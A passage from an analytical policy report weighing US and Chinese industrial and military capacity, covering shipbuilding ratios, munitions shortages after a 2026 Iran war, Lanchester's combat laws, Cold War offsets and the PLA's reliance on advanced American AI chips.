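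- **Enabling industries**, such as cars. A country could do without new cars for years, but the skills and suppliers of the car industry also support the makers of tanks and trucks.
- **Nonstrategic industries**, such as furniture and toys, along with most services.

The first three groups contain 216 "power industries", about 22 per cent of the total. ITIF considers commercial shipbuilding and consumer electronics important mainly because they support their military counterparts. This argument is more careful than adding up tonnes of output, and it suggests that China's lead in ships and electronics matters more than its lead in cement.

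ITIF then scores each power industry from 1 (strong) to 5 (weak) using two trade measures. The first divides a product's share of US exports by its share of world exports. The second measures how heavily the United States depends on China for imports of the product. Of the 177 industries with enough data, 23 scored 1 or 2, and 25 scored 4 or 5. Explosives, small arms and aircraft parts scored 1, and aircraft engines scored 2. Computers and storage batteries scored 4.

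The United States is therefore strong in many finished weapons and aircraft, but weak in some of the goods that go into newer weapons. However, the scores are based on trade, not production capacity, and they miss Chinese goods that reach the United States through countries like Vietnam. ITIF had complete data for only two of the defence industries, ammunition and shipbuilding. Both scored well on average, even though American shipyards produce far less than China's.

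### The "232 times" slide

The best-known comparison of the two countries' industries comes from an Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI) slide that began circulating online in 2023. It put China's shipbuilding capacity at about 23.25 million tons and America's at less than 100,000 tons, which makes China's at least 232 times as large. *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* reports that the US Navy confirmed the slide was genuine. The Navy also said that ONI had compiled it from public sources to provide context, not as a thorough study of Chinese commercial shipbuilding.

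Most of this capacity is for merchant ships. The slide uses gross tons, which reflect a ship's internal volume. One large container ship can measure more than 200,000 gross tons, over twice the slide's figure for the United States. Navies normally describe warships by displacement, which is a weight, but this is also a poor measure of the work needed to build them. *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025) cites an estimate that one aircraft carrier gives a yard as much work as 10 bulk carriers or supertankers. The difference in cost is larger. Unofficial estimates put China's third carrier at $6–8 billion, around 50 times the price of a new supertanker.

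The ratio is also unstable because the American figure is so close to zero. China delivered 39.1 million gross tons of merchant ships in 2024, according to the UN trade agency's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). The trade magazine WorkBoat, using the same agency's data, reported American deliveries of 30,782 tons, which gives a ratio of about 1,270 to 1. Funaiole put the US share of world output that year at 0.11 per cent, which would make the ratio about 500 to 1. The two estimates of American output differ by less than the tonnage of one large ship.

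ONI's estimate on the slide that naval work made up over 70 per cent of China's shipbuilding revenue also looks doubtful. The China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), the state company that builds most of China's warships, earned only 23 per cent of its revenue from defence in 2023, according to *Ship Wars*. The national share should be lower still, because most other Chinese yards do little or no naval work.

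Counts of actual warships show a much smaller Chinese lead:

| Warships launched | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyers, about 2014–2023 | 23 | 11 | 2.1 |
| Nuclear submarines, 2021–2025 | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Nuclear submarines by tonnage, 2021–2025 | 79,000 tons | 55,500 tons | 1.4 |

The destroyer figures are from CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*, which also reports that China has launched eight cruisers since 2017 and the United States none. The submarine figures are from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, as reported in Lendon's *China is building submarines faster than ever, think tank says*. The new submarines averaged about 7,900 tons in both countries.

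China is building major warships in these classes faster than the United States, but at no more than about twice the rate. The number of ships in service still reflects earlier American production. CSIS counted 73 American destroyers and 42 Chinese ones in 2023. Forecast International's *Production and Power* (2026) similarly cautions that a higher launch rate for submarines does not by itself mean the overall balance has reversed.

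The slide is more useful as a rough guide to spare capacity. According to ONI, China has more than 50 dry docks that could hold an aircraft carrier. In a war it could use docks, cranes and welders from its merchant shipyards to repair damaged ships and build transports. Building more destroyers would be harder, because they also need radars, missiles, naval engines and workers who know how to install them. How much this capacity would help depends mostly on how long the war lasted.

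### How foreign orders support China's warship yards

China's merchant and naval shipbuilding overlap more than America's. Funaiole and his colleagues at CSIS studied 307 Chinese yards active between 2019 and 2024. Twelve were CSSC yards known to build warships, and 23 were other CSSC yards with close military ties. These 35 yards produced about 40 per cent of China's merchant tonnage, and roughly three-quarters of their merchant output went to foreign buyers.

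Many of the buyers were from countries friendly to the United States, including Denmark, France, Greece, Japan and South Korea, and some were from Taiwan. CSIS's *Murky Waters* found that over 15 per cent of the fleet of Evergreen, a large Taiwanese shipping company, came from yards that also build Chinese warships. At the Jiangnan yard in Shanghai, China's third aircraft carrier occupied a dry dock that had earlier held a container ship for the French company CMA CGM, according to CSIS's *In the Shadow of Warships*.

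A shipyard has to pay for its docks, cranes, designers and much of its workforce whether or not it is busy. If foreign orders for merchant ships cover most of those costs, the navy can pay less for each warship. Naval contracts also keep yards open when the merchant market is weak and foreign competitors have to close. CSSC can also move assets between its commercial and naval businesses. In 2016 one of its parts transferred a large commercial yard in Qingdao to Wuchang, a company that builds submarines.

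Foreign technology has contributed too. Funaiole cites arms-transfer records showing that Chinese factories built 210 diesel engines under licence for 72 small warships and 33 destroyers. Some were French designs, and others were probably German.

The size of the subsidy is much less clear. *Ship Wars* said in 2025 that commercial revenue "effectively" subsidised naval expansion. Funaiole was more cautious in his 2026 testimony, saying that individual revenue streams were impossible to trace but that foreign revenue "likely" helped to cover shared fixed costs. He also acknowledged that warships and merchant ships need different designs and methods, so building both can make a yard less efficient. Yards outside CSSC built 60 per cent of China's merchant tonnage, and most of that came from private or foreign-owned yards with little military work.

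Buyers have ordinary commercial reasons to choose Chinese yards. OECD (2026) found that Chinese-built ships were about 5 to 14 per cent cheaper than comparable ships from other major builders, depending on the type. China can also often deliver sooner. More than two-thirds of its deliveries in 2025 went to foreign owners, measured in tonnage adjusted for the work each type of ship requires. A war would probably end most of that business. The navy could then take over the docks, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

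### Adding the allies

China produces 11.7 times as much steel as the United States, but 2.7 times as much as the United States, Japan, South Korea, the European Union and Britain combined. The change is even greater in merchant ships, where the allies together delivered 32.1 million gross tons in 2025, compared with China's 38.0 million. In manufacturing by value, the United States, the eurozone and Japan together produce about a third more than China. ITIF's *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026) found that OECD countries still accounted for 58 per cent of output in advanced industries in 2022, down from 64 per cent a decade earlier.

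These ratios assume that every ally would make its industry available to the United States during a war with China, which is unlikely. Japan has the strongest reason to take part, because US forces would need its bases and China might attack them. South Korea would have to consider North Korea and its own trade with China. European governments might limit themselves to sanctions and some military supplies, especially if they still felt threatened by Russia. If only Japan joined, China's lead would be 5.9 to 1 in steel and 3.7 to 1 in merchant ships.

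Willing allies might also be unable to produce at their peacetime rate. South Korean and Japanese shipyards are within range of Chinese missiles, and both countries import nearly all their iron ore and most of their energy by sea. US law prohibits building American naval vessels in foreign yards unless the president grants an exception, so for now allied yards add more to repair and transport capacity than to the number of US warships. China could get help too, most likely from Russia, but adding Russian steel to China's would raise the ratio of their output to that of the allied side only from 2.7 to 2.9.

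The allies' strong position in shipbuilding is already weakening. At the end of 2025 Chinese yards had orders for 204 million gross tons, compared with 97.5 million in South Korea, Japan and Europe together. If yards everywhere took equally long to fill their orders, the ratio of Chinese to allied output would rise from 1.2 to about 2.1. In the first quarter of 2026 China won 84.9 per cent of new orders by carrying capacity, according to Chinese industry figures reported by Yang (2026). Japan's government wants to double the country's capacity to 18 million gross tons a year by 2035, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *China maintains shipbuilding dominance as rivals pursue strategic shifts*. That would still be less than half of what China delivered in 2025.

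## How far does industrial output decide a war, and can better technology make up for it?

Industrial output matters more the longer a war lasts. In the first weeks, both sides fight with the weapons they already have. Later, only the output a country can turn into weapons counts directly. Better technology can make up for smaller numbers, but it often has to be much better, and the side that has it still needs a large supply of weapons.

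### From steel to warships

Ten more American destroyers of about 9,000 tonnes each would displace about 90,000 tonnes in total. Even if all of that were steel, American mills could make it in less than ten hours at their 2025 rate of 81.9 million tonnes a year. But at their 2014–2023 pace, American yards would take about nine years to launch the ships, because shipbuilding is limited by berths, welders, engines and radars rather than by steel.

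Political scientists have run into the same problem when measuring power. One widely used index, the Composite Index of National Capability, includes iron and steel production along with population, energy use and military spending. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argued that such totals are misleading because they ignore how much a country needs to feed, police and govern its own people. China had a larger economy than Britain in the early nineteenth century but lost the Opium Wars. Beckley found that multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per person predicted the winners of past conflicts better than such totals did. The United States scores higher than China on this measure, but today's China, unlike imperial China, can build modern warships.

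A country's ability to convert civilian industry to arms production also depends on what capacity its government has paid to keep ready. In 2024 CNN reported a NATO estimate that Russia was making about three million artillery shells a year, while the United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million. Their combined economies were many times the size of Russia's, but Russia had kept its old shell factories and ran them around the clock. China's wartime production could likewise be much higher or lower than its civilian output would lead us to expect.

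### Short wars and long wars

The Pacific war of 1941–1945 had a short-war phase and a long-war phase. In June 1942 American pilots sank four Japanese aircraft carriers at the Battle of Midway, flying from three carriers that had entered service before Pearl Harbor. The first of the new Essex-class carriers joined the fleet on the last day of 1942, and American yards completed 16 more before the war ended. Japan could not match that. American industry decided the later years of the war, but it could do little to affect the first six months, even though Congress had started paying for a much larger fleet in 1940.

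Modern missiles take even longer to arrive. According to Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, the Pentagon needs several months to sign a contract after Congress provides the money. The manufacturer may then take about three years to deliver the first missile and nearly another year to deliver the rest. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* puts the total at about 52 months. In a war, the Pentagon could sign contracts faster, pay for extra shifts and take missiles meant for allies, but a missile ordered on the first day would probably still come too late for a war of a few months.

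Jones (2023), in *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared for a Possible Conflict*, reported that the United States ran out of some long-range precision weapons in less than a week in a series of CSIS wargames about Taiwan. If an invasion succeeded or failed within a month, neither country's steelworks would have time to affect the result.

A failed invasion might not end the war, though. China could turn to a blockade and rebuild its fleet, and its docks, drone factories and merchant ships would then matter a great deal. Both sides would also try to damage each other's production. Many of China's shipyards are on the coast within range of American missiles, while most American factories are out of reach of Chinese conventional weapons. American strikes would reduce China's industrial advantage, provided the United States still had long-range missiles and was willing to risk escalation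 by attacking the mainland.

### American missile stocks after the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the 39 days before a ceasefire, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and shot down large numbers of Iranian missiles and drones. Further operations followed. The exact size of US munitions stocks is secret, so analysts estimate it from budget documents and reports of munitions used.

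The table combines Park's May 2026 estimates of output and recovery times with later estimates of use. The usage estimates come from CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* and John's *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (2026), which reports CSIS's updated figures for the Tomahawk and Patriot.

| Weapon | Purpose | Share of prewar stock used | Recent output per year | Planned output per year | Return to prewar stock |
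|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Hits land targets from ships and submarines | About a third (over 1,000) | Under 200 | Over 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| Patriot | Intercepts missiles and aircraft, from land | About two-thirds | 600–650 | 2,000 | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | Intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, from land | About half | 96 | 400 | End of 2029 |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | Intercept missiles and aircraft, from ships | About a third | – | Over 500 (SM-6) | Early 2029 |
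| JASSM | Hits land targets from aircraft | About a third (over 1,100) | About 500 | – | By mid-2027 |

The Patriot date may be too optimistic. Small Wars Journal, drawing on CSIS's April estimates, reported that the prewar stock was 2,330 and that 1,060 to 1,430 were used in the first 39 days. By August, more than 1,500 had been used, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). In addition, about half of the new Patriots produced each year go to other countries.

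American forces fired a little over 1,000 Tomahawks and a little over 1,000 JASSMs, both made by the same national economy. The Air Force had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, so the JASSM factory was already running at full speed. But the military had bought an average of just 86 Tomahawks a year. In 39 days it fired more than five years' worth of recent Tomahawk production, and replacing those missiles will take until late 2030.

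Orders were low partly because the Pentagon planned for short regional wars after 1991, and because the armed services often preferred to spend money on ships and aircraft, which are visible and last for decades. As manufacturers adapted to low orders, the number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5, and those left kept little spare capacity.

Washington is now trying to fix the shortage by buying more munitions. The 2027 budget request includes 785 Tomahawks and 3,203 Patriots, but the first Tomahawks would arrive in March 2030 and the first Patriots in May 2029. Better management might help too. John reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in November 2026 that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production to its needs, and no office with the authority to carry one out.

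These shortages would affect some parts of a war with China more than others. American forces have barely used their long-range anti-ship missiles against Iran, so the weapons best suited to sinking an invasion fleet remain, though there were too few to begin with. The greater loss is in interceptors, which would have to protect bases in Japan and Guam. CSIS notes that cheaper bombs are plentiful and just as accurate as the expensive missiles. But it also warns that US forces might have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles (about 480 kilometres), as reported in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026). Aircraft would then have to fly much closer to China's air defences.

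Some analysts doubt that the United States needs a much larger arms industry. They argue that the industry is financially healthy, that defence companies lobby for more orders, and that new factories would be costly to keep open in peacetime, according to Jones and Palmer (2024), who disagree with them in *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*. The war with Iran has weakened the critics' case, at least for interceptors. President Trump reportedly called off a major attack in July 2026 because of an interceptor shortage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

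### Does China acquire weapons five to six times faster?

Jones and Palmer also wrote that China was acquiring advanced weapons "five to six times faster than the United States", now one of the most quoted figures in this debate. They attributed it to "some U.S. government estimates", but Jones's summary of the same study, *China Outpacing U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, stated the figure as a fact.

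Major General Cameron Holt, then an Air Force procurement official, used the figure in a 2022 speech, before the study appeared. It is ambiguous because "faster" could mean more weapons delivered each year or less time between designing a weapon and putting it into service. For major warships, China's lead in launches is at most about two to one. The gap may well be larger for missiles, but China does not publish its output. The figure is reasonable evidence that American officials were worried, but weak evidence of how large the gap is.

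### Lanchester's laws

How much better would the smaller side's weapons have to be? Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed a simple way to calculate this during the First World War. Let A and B be the number of units each side still has. Let α be the rate at which one unit of A destroys units of B, and β the rate at which one unit of B destroys units of A. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

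dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two forces change in size. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. The two sides are evenly matched when αA² = βB². Under this square law, a force's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its units and to the square of their number.

If a force of 100 units fights one of 200, the larger force's twofold advantage in numbers is squared, so each unit of the smaller force must be four times as effective for an even fight. If better weapons make its units only twice as effective, the smaller force loses all 100 of them and destroys about 59, leaving the larger force with √(200² − 2 × 100²), or about 141 units.

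Numbers matter less under Lanchester's linear law, which fits two situations. One is a fight in a narrow space, such as a mountain pass, where only a few units from each side can engage at a time. The other is fire at an area instead of at individual targets, where a larger force in the same area offers more targets, which cancels out part of the benefit of having more guns. The equations become dA/dt = −βAB and dB/dt = −αAB, and αA − βB stays constant, so 100 units can match 200 if each is twice as effective.

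Under the square law, a side also gains by dividing its enemy. Suppose the 100 units are twice as effective but meet the 200 in two separate groups of 100. They destroy the first group and have about 71 units left, exactly enough to draw with the second. They would have to be four times as effective to draw with all 200 at once. The total number of Chinese and American ships therefore matters less than how many can fight in the same place at the same time. The United States would benefit if it could find and attack Chinese ships in small groups, but China could do the same to American forces arriving from across the Pacific.

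Both laws leave out surprise, terrain, retreat, reinforcements and ammunition shortages, and they treat all units on a side as identical. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested them in 2004 against daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes, two large Second World War battles. None of the basic laws fitted the data well, and none did consistently better than the others. Missile battles at sea differ even more from Lanchester's assumptions, because a few salvos may decide them and interceptors can stop a small salvo completely. The laws still help explain why a modest advantage in quality may not be enough against a much larger force.

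### How the United States offset Soviet numbers

During the Cold War, Warsaw Pact armies had far more tanks and artillery in Europe than NATO did. American planners sought to make up for the difference with technology instead of matching the enemy weapon for weapon, an approach they called an offset.

In the first offset, in the 1950s, President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which was cheaper than keeping an army there as large as the Soviet one. This worked best while the Soviet Union had few ways to hit American cities. As the Soviet arsenal grew, the threat to start a nuclear war over West Germany became harder to believe.

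The second offset began in the 1970s under Defense Secretary Harold Brown and William Perry, his head of research. It combined guided weapons, stealth aircraft and sensors that could find tank columns far behind the front. All of these depended on microelectronics, in which the United States was well ahead. Soviet commanders took the programme seriously, and in 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff, warned that new conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones.

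This history is the best precedent for the argument behind the chip controls, because a lead in computing offset a larger arsenal. But neither offset was tested in a war with the Soviet Union, and technology did not replace spending. According to Jones and Palmer, the United States devoted 9 to 11 per cent of its GDP to defence under Eisenhower and over 6 per cent under Reagan, compared with roughly 3 per cent in 2024. Perry later helped shrink the arms industry. In 1993, as deputy defence secretary, he told company executives at a dinner known as "the Last Supper" to merge or move into other businesses.

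The Pentagon announced a third offset in 2014, this time with China in mind and centred on AI and autonomous systems. The name soon fell out of use. A later programme with similar aims, Replicator, was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Press reports put the number delivered by its 2025 deadline in the hundreds. The technology existed, but the Pentagon was slow to buy it in quantity.

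### Iraq in 1991 and Ukraine since 2022

The 1991 Gulf War seemed to prove the second offset right. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, much of it with Soviet equipment. A US-led coalition destroyed or drove out the Iraqi forces in Kuwait in six weeks, and fewer than 300 coalition troops died in combat. Stealth aircraft bombed Baghdad on the first night, and American tank crews with thermal sights could hit Iraqi tanks whose crews could not see them.

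The coalition was not heavily outnumbered, though. It had far more modern aircraft than Iraq and took five months to build up its forces without being attacked. A later study by government auditors found that guided weapons made up only about 8 per cent of the bomb tonnage. Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone could not explain the coalition's low losses. Iraqi units had dug poor positions and failed to post guards who could warn them of an attack. In computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided such mistakes, or if the Americans lost their technical advantages. Biddle concluded that better technology had mainly helped a skilled army exploit the mistakes of an unskilled one. If he is right, we can learn little from the outcome about a war with China unless the PLA turns out to be as badly trained as Iraq's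 army was.

Ukraine's experience has been different. Its most important new weapon is a small explosive drone that costs a few hundred dollars. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in 2025 that such drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's explosive drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the operator. Ukraine therefore needs enormous numbers of them, and its government says it made more than two million in 2024.

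Neither side in the Ukraine war has kept a technical lead for long. A new method often works for only a few months before the other side copies or counters it. When Russia jammed the radio links of Ukrainian drones, Ukraine changed frequencies. When Russia began guiding drones through long optical fibres, which nobody can jam, Ukraine copied the idea.

Still, technology has helped Ukraine, the smaller country, a great deal. Drones partly made up for its shortage of shells, and it used missiles and explosive boats to sink or damage a large part of Russia's Black Sea Fleet despite having almost no warships. Ukraine offset Russian numbers with cheap products that it could replace quickly rather than with a few superior ones. China has the world's largest industry for making such products.

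The lesson does not apply directly to Taiwan. CSIS notes that the small drones used in Ukraine can fly only about 20 miles (32 kilometres), not far enough to cross the strait. They might help Taiwan's army fight Chinese troops on the beaches, but US forces would need larger drones with much longer ranges.

### How hard is it to copy a military technology?

An offset is useful only while the rival cannot copy it. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that copying advanced weapons has become much harder since the nineteenth century. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships comparable to Britain's. A modern fighter has far more interacting components, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work together lies in the experience of engineers and companies, which is harder for spies to steal than blueprints.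 Gilli and Gilli's main example is China's effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Despite extensive cyber espionage, China had great trouble making a suitable engine.

China has since built several hundred J-20 stealth fighters and now makes its own engines for them. This suggests that complexity delays a determined rival by a decade or two but does not stop it. It does not refute the argument, however, because the F-22 entered service in 2005 and the J-20 may still be inferior to it.

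The argument fits chipmaking equipment very well, because lithography machines are among the most complex products made. It fits AI models less well, because researchers publish many of their methods, and anyone with suitable chips and a copy of a model's weights can run the model. Small drones are even easier to copy, as the war in Ukraine has shown.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the greatest economic gains from a general-purpose technology go to the country that spreads it most widely. General-purpose technologies are ones that many industries can use, such as electricity. Ding thinks the usual focus on who invents a technology is misplaced. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States did better at spreading machine tools and mass-production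 methods across its economy, partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in important parts of the electronics industry, but the United States used computers in more industries and had more people trained to work with them.

The theory is mainly about economic power, and spreading a technology through an economy can take decades. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the theory to armed forces, using electricity as their main example. They expected the military effects of AI to be broad but gradual, and to depend on skills and industries in the civilian economy.

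On this view, training a better model first gives a country little military advantage if its forces are slow to use it. This could favour either side. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. ITIF's *Washington Is Still in Denial About China's Techno-Economic Challenge* makes the opposite case for manufacturing, citing electric vehicles, solar panels and batteries, which American inventors helped to develop and Chinese companies now produce at much larger scale. Freymann and Halem make a similar complaint about American weapons.

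### Could AI be the next offset?

AI could offset Chinese numbers in at least three ways. The most immediate is better targeting and coordination, because it would improve weapons the United States already owns. Freymann and Halem estimate that US forces have roughly 400 long-range anti-ship missiles. If a quarter of them hit their targets, and it takes two hits to disable a ship, they could disable 50 ships. If AI doubled the hit rate by helping commanders tell real ships from decoys, the same missiles could disable 100. That would be as good as building another 400 missiles, and it might take months instead of years. Better coordination could also help US forces attack Chinese ships a few at a time, which under the square law greatly reduces the quality they need to offset China's numbers.

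AI can make a small stock of missiles go further, but only up to a point, and it cannot replace missiles once they are used. Even if every missile hit, 400 missiles could disable only 200 ships in this example, and China could respond with more decoys, jamming and interceptors.

Autonomous weapons are a second possibility. They need no pilot and no radio link that an enemy could jam, so a few people could control very many of them. *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the Pentagon buy drones and other cheap guided weapons in bulk, because it cannot expand production of submarines and advanced missiles enough within two years. One candidate is LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone. It costs about $35,000, so the price of one JASSM cruise missile would buy 74 of them. But CSIS gives LUCAS a range of roughly 500 miles (800 kilometres) and a 40-pound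 warhead, while a JASSM carries 1,000 pounds and is much harder to detect. *Out of Ammo* gives considerably higher figures for the drone's range and payload.

If both sides rely on swarms of cheap drones, China has an advantage because it has more factories for motors, batteries and airframes. American software would have to be good enough to make up for this. The Pentagon has started to spend more, and one programme aims to buy 300,000 short-range drones and bring the price down to $2,300 each. But Doshi and colleagues found in August 2026 that the Pentagon still had over 90 per cent of the money that Congress provided for such weapons in its large budget act of 2025 left to spend.

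Finally, AI could improve the factories themselves. It could help engineers design weapons that are easier to build, find faults earlier and plan the work of thousands of suppliers. With capable robots, it might also reduce the shortage of welders and machinists. If the United States did this much sooner than China, it could narrow the industrial gap directly. This is probably the most ambitious argument for an AI offset. Some supporters of the controls expect AI to speed up research so much that even a short lead in models could produce a large lead in weapons.

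A better design still has to be manufactured. Companies must build test stands, order machine tools and find more suppliers of parts such as solid rocket motors, which have long held back American missile production. China could use AI in its factories too, and it has more of them to improve. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. If AI raised productivity by the same percentage in both countries, China's lead in total output would grow. AI-run factories could therefore offset that lead only if the United States adopted them much faster than China, or if China lacked the computing power to run them.

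## Which military capabilities depend on advanced chips?

Most of the weapons in a war over Taiwan would work just as well without advanced chips. Missiles, radars and aircraft run mainly on mature chips, which China makes itself. Advanced chips matter most for AI systems that sift intelligence, help commanders plan, choose targets or break into computer networks. A shortage of advanced chips would therefore leave China's arsenal intact but could make the PLA slower at finding targets and deciding how to attack them.

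| Military use | Computing it needs | Can China supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles, radars, aircraft electronics | Mature chips inside the weapon | Almost entirely |
| Recognising targets from a drone | One small processor on board | Mostly |
| Simulating weapons | A supercomputer, or a few dozen AI chips for smaller problems | Largely |
| Training a large AI model | Thousands of AI chips or more, for weeks or months | With difficulty at the frontier |
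| Running models for intelligence, planning and targeting | Anything from eight AI chips to many thousands, all the time | Easily on a small scale, less so on a large one |
| Cyber operations | The same, plus the best model available | Depends on the quality of its models |

### Missiles, radars and weapons simulation

A missile's guidance computer reads a few sensors, works out where the missile is and adjusts the fins many times a second. Chips from the 1990s could do this, and engineers often prefer older designs known to survive heat and vibration. Radars need special chips to send and receive signals. The best of these use gallium nitride, and China produces nearly all the world's gallium.

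The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* concluded in 2023 that China was already a world leader in missile and space technology, and that tighter US controls were unlikely to affect its future innovation in either. Public evidence since then has not overturned that judgement, but it suggests that AI chips can help with research and design.

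Engineers use simulations to test a weapon's design before they build it, such as by calculating how air flows around a missile, how its skin heats up or how a warhead explodes. China can run its largest simulations on supercomputers with Chinese processors, so it does not depend on Nvidia for them. Nvidia's newest chips are also not always better for this work. Physical simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, while AI can use 16 bits or fewer, and Nvidia has cut back on 64-bit arithmetic in some recent chips.

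A few older AI chips are enough for smaller problems. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters report, covers Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. In April 2026, one of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan (about $53,000) for computing services with at least 24 Nvidia A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. On paper, 24 A100s can do about 470 trillion 64-bit operations a second. BlueGene/L achieved roughly the same speed in 2007, when it was the world's fastest computer and the United States used it to simulate nuclear weapons. Export controls can hardly keep quantities this small out of a country the size of China.

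### Training and running AI models

Training a large model takes far more chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about two months to train its V3 model in 2024. Armed forces seldom train such models themselves. They can adjust a finished model with their own data, which takes few chips. Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school rented two servers with eight H200s each for this kind of work, according to Baptista.

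Running a model takes little computing power for one user but a great deal for a whole army. An officer who asks for a summary twice a day adds little to demand, but a system that processes every intercepted message or compares thousands of versions of a plan needs a steady supply of chips, and needs the most during a crisis.

In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Sam Bresnick (2026) argues that combining data from many sensors, running large language models and supporting commanders' decisions all require advanced chips, but that computer vision, such as a drone's ability to recognise a tank, often does not. He supports strict controls but thinks it unreasonable to expect them to damage Chinese military AI across the board.

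Training data can be scarcer than chips. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst who previously worked on AI at the Pentagon, pointed out in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023) that a model's training data must closely resemble the conditions in which the model will work. He gave satellite images as an easy case, because satellites photograph foreign forces every day and experts can label the pictures. A robotic tank's targeting computer is much harder, since a country at peace has few chances to collect the right data, and more chips would do little to solve that problem.

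### What Chinese procurement records show

Chinese military units keep asking for American chips in tenders, which are public invitations to bid for a contract. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA does not need these chips and "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 343 contracts for AI equipment from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records. A later CSET study identified 97 individual AI chips in PLA purchase records. American companies had designed nearly all of them, and CSET found no military contracts for Chinese-designed AI chips. That may have changed, because Chinese chips have improved and many recent tenders require domestic technology.

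For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They searched a larger collection for keywords, used a language model to judge whether each document concerned AI, and then read many of the results themselves. Their definition of "AI-related" includes drones, data collection and factory robots, so the total overstates the number of projects that would count as AI under a narrower definition.

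The PLA wanted software that could support targeting decisions, predict political events and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles (320 kilometres). It also wanted to detect objects under the sea. Some of these projects involved mapping normal ocean noise, temperature and salinity, which could make a submarine easier to pick out. They needed so much data that the PLA asked for extra storage and computing power. This is the most direct link in the records between computing and the American submarine advantage.

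McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, turned to the chips themselves in April 2026. They found hundreds of PLA tenders for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Three of their examples give an idea of the scale:

- In July 2024 a PLA unit wanted 10 million "core hours" on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. If these were ordinary processor cores, a dozen modern servers could do the work in a year.
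- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Such work could help a missile recognise its target or an aircraft avoid detection.
- In July 2025 the PLA requested a server with Nvidia H20s for a simulation system, possibly to model weapons.

The cases that became public in late 2026 are somewhat stronger evidence, because they include purchases as well as requests. Baptista reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from that year. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's management school bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for about $123,000. The university has been on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, since 2001, but a military purpose is less obvious when the buyer is a management school. Beihang University, which does research for military aviation, bought four A800s. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia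 degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, adds the Harbin Institute of Technology, whose July 2025 procurement notice described a server with eight A100s. The US had blacklisted the institute in 2020 over efforts to obtain American technology for Chinese missile programmes.

Northwestern Polytechnical bought or rented about 58 chips in total. It paid about $61,000 for each H200 it bought, slightly more than the most expensive AI chips cost on the open market in late 2025. But the cybersecurity school paid only about $1.50 per chip per hour for its rental. A blacklisted university could apparently rent a small number of banned chips without paying much of a premium.

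The procurement records do not show what the chips did for the PLA. A tender shows only that a unit wanted to buy something. An award is better evidence, since Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can deliver, but it does not prove delivery or military use. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, and many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments. They also could not tell whether any of the resulting systems worked. Outsiders would struggle to check their findings, because the tenders are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually. The records also leave out secret contracts, so they could understate the PLA's use of American chips as easily as overstate it.

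### Military-civil fusion

The PLA can also benefit from American chips it doesn't own by using models that Chinese companies trained on them. China encourages this through military-civil fusion, a policy of making civilian technology, companies and researchers available to the armed forces. The Commission concluded in 2023 that this policy had brought rapid progress in military AI.

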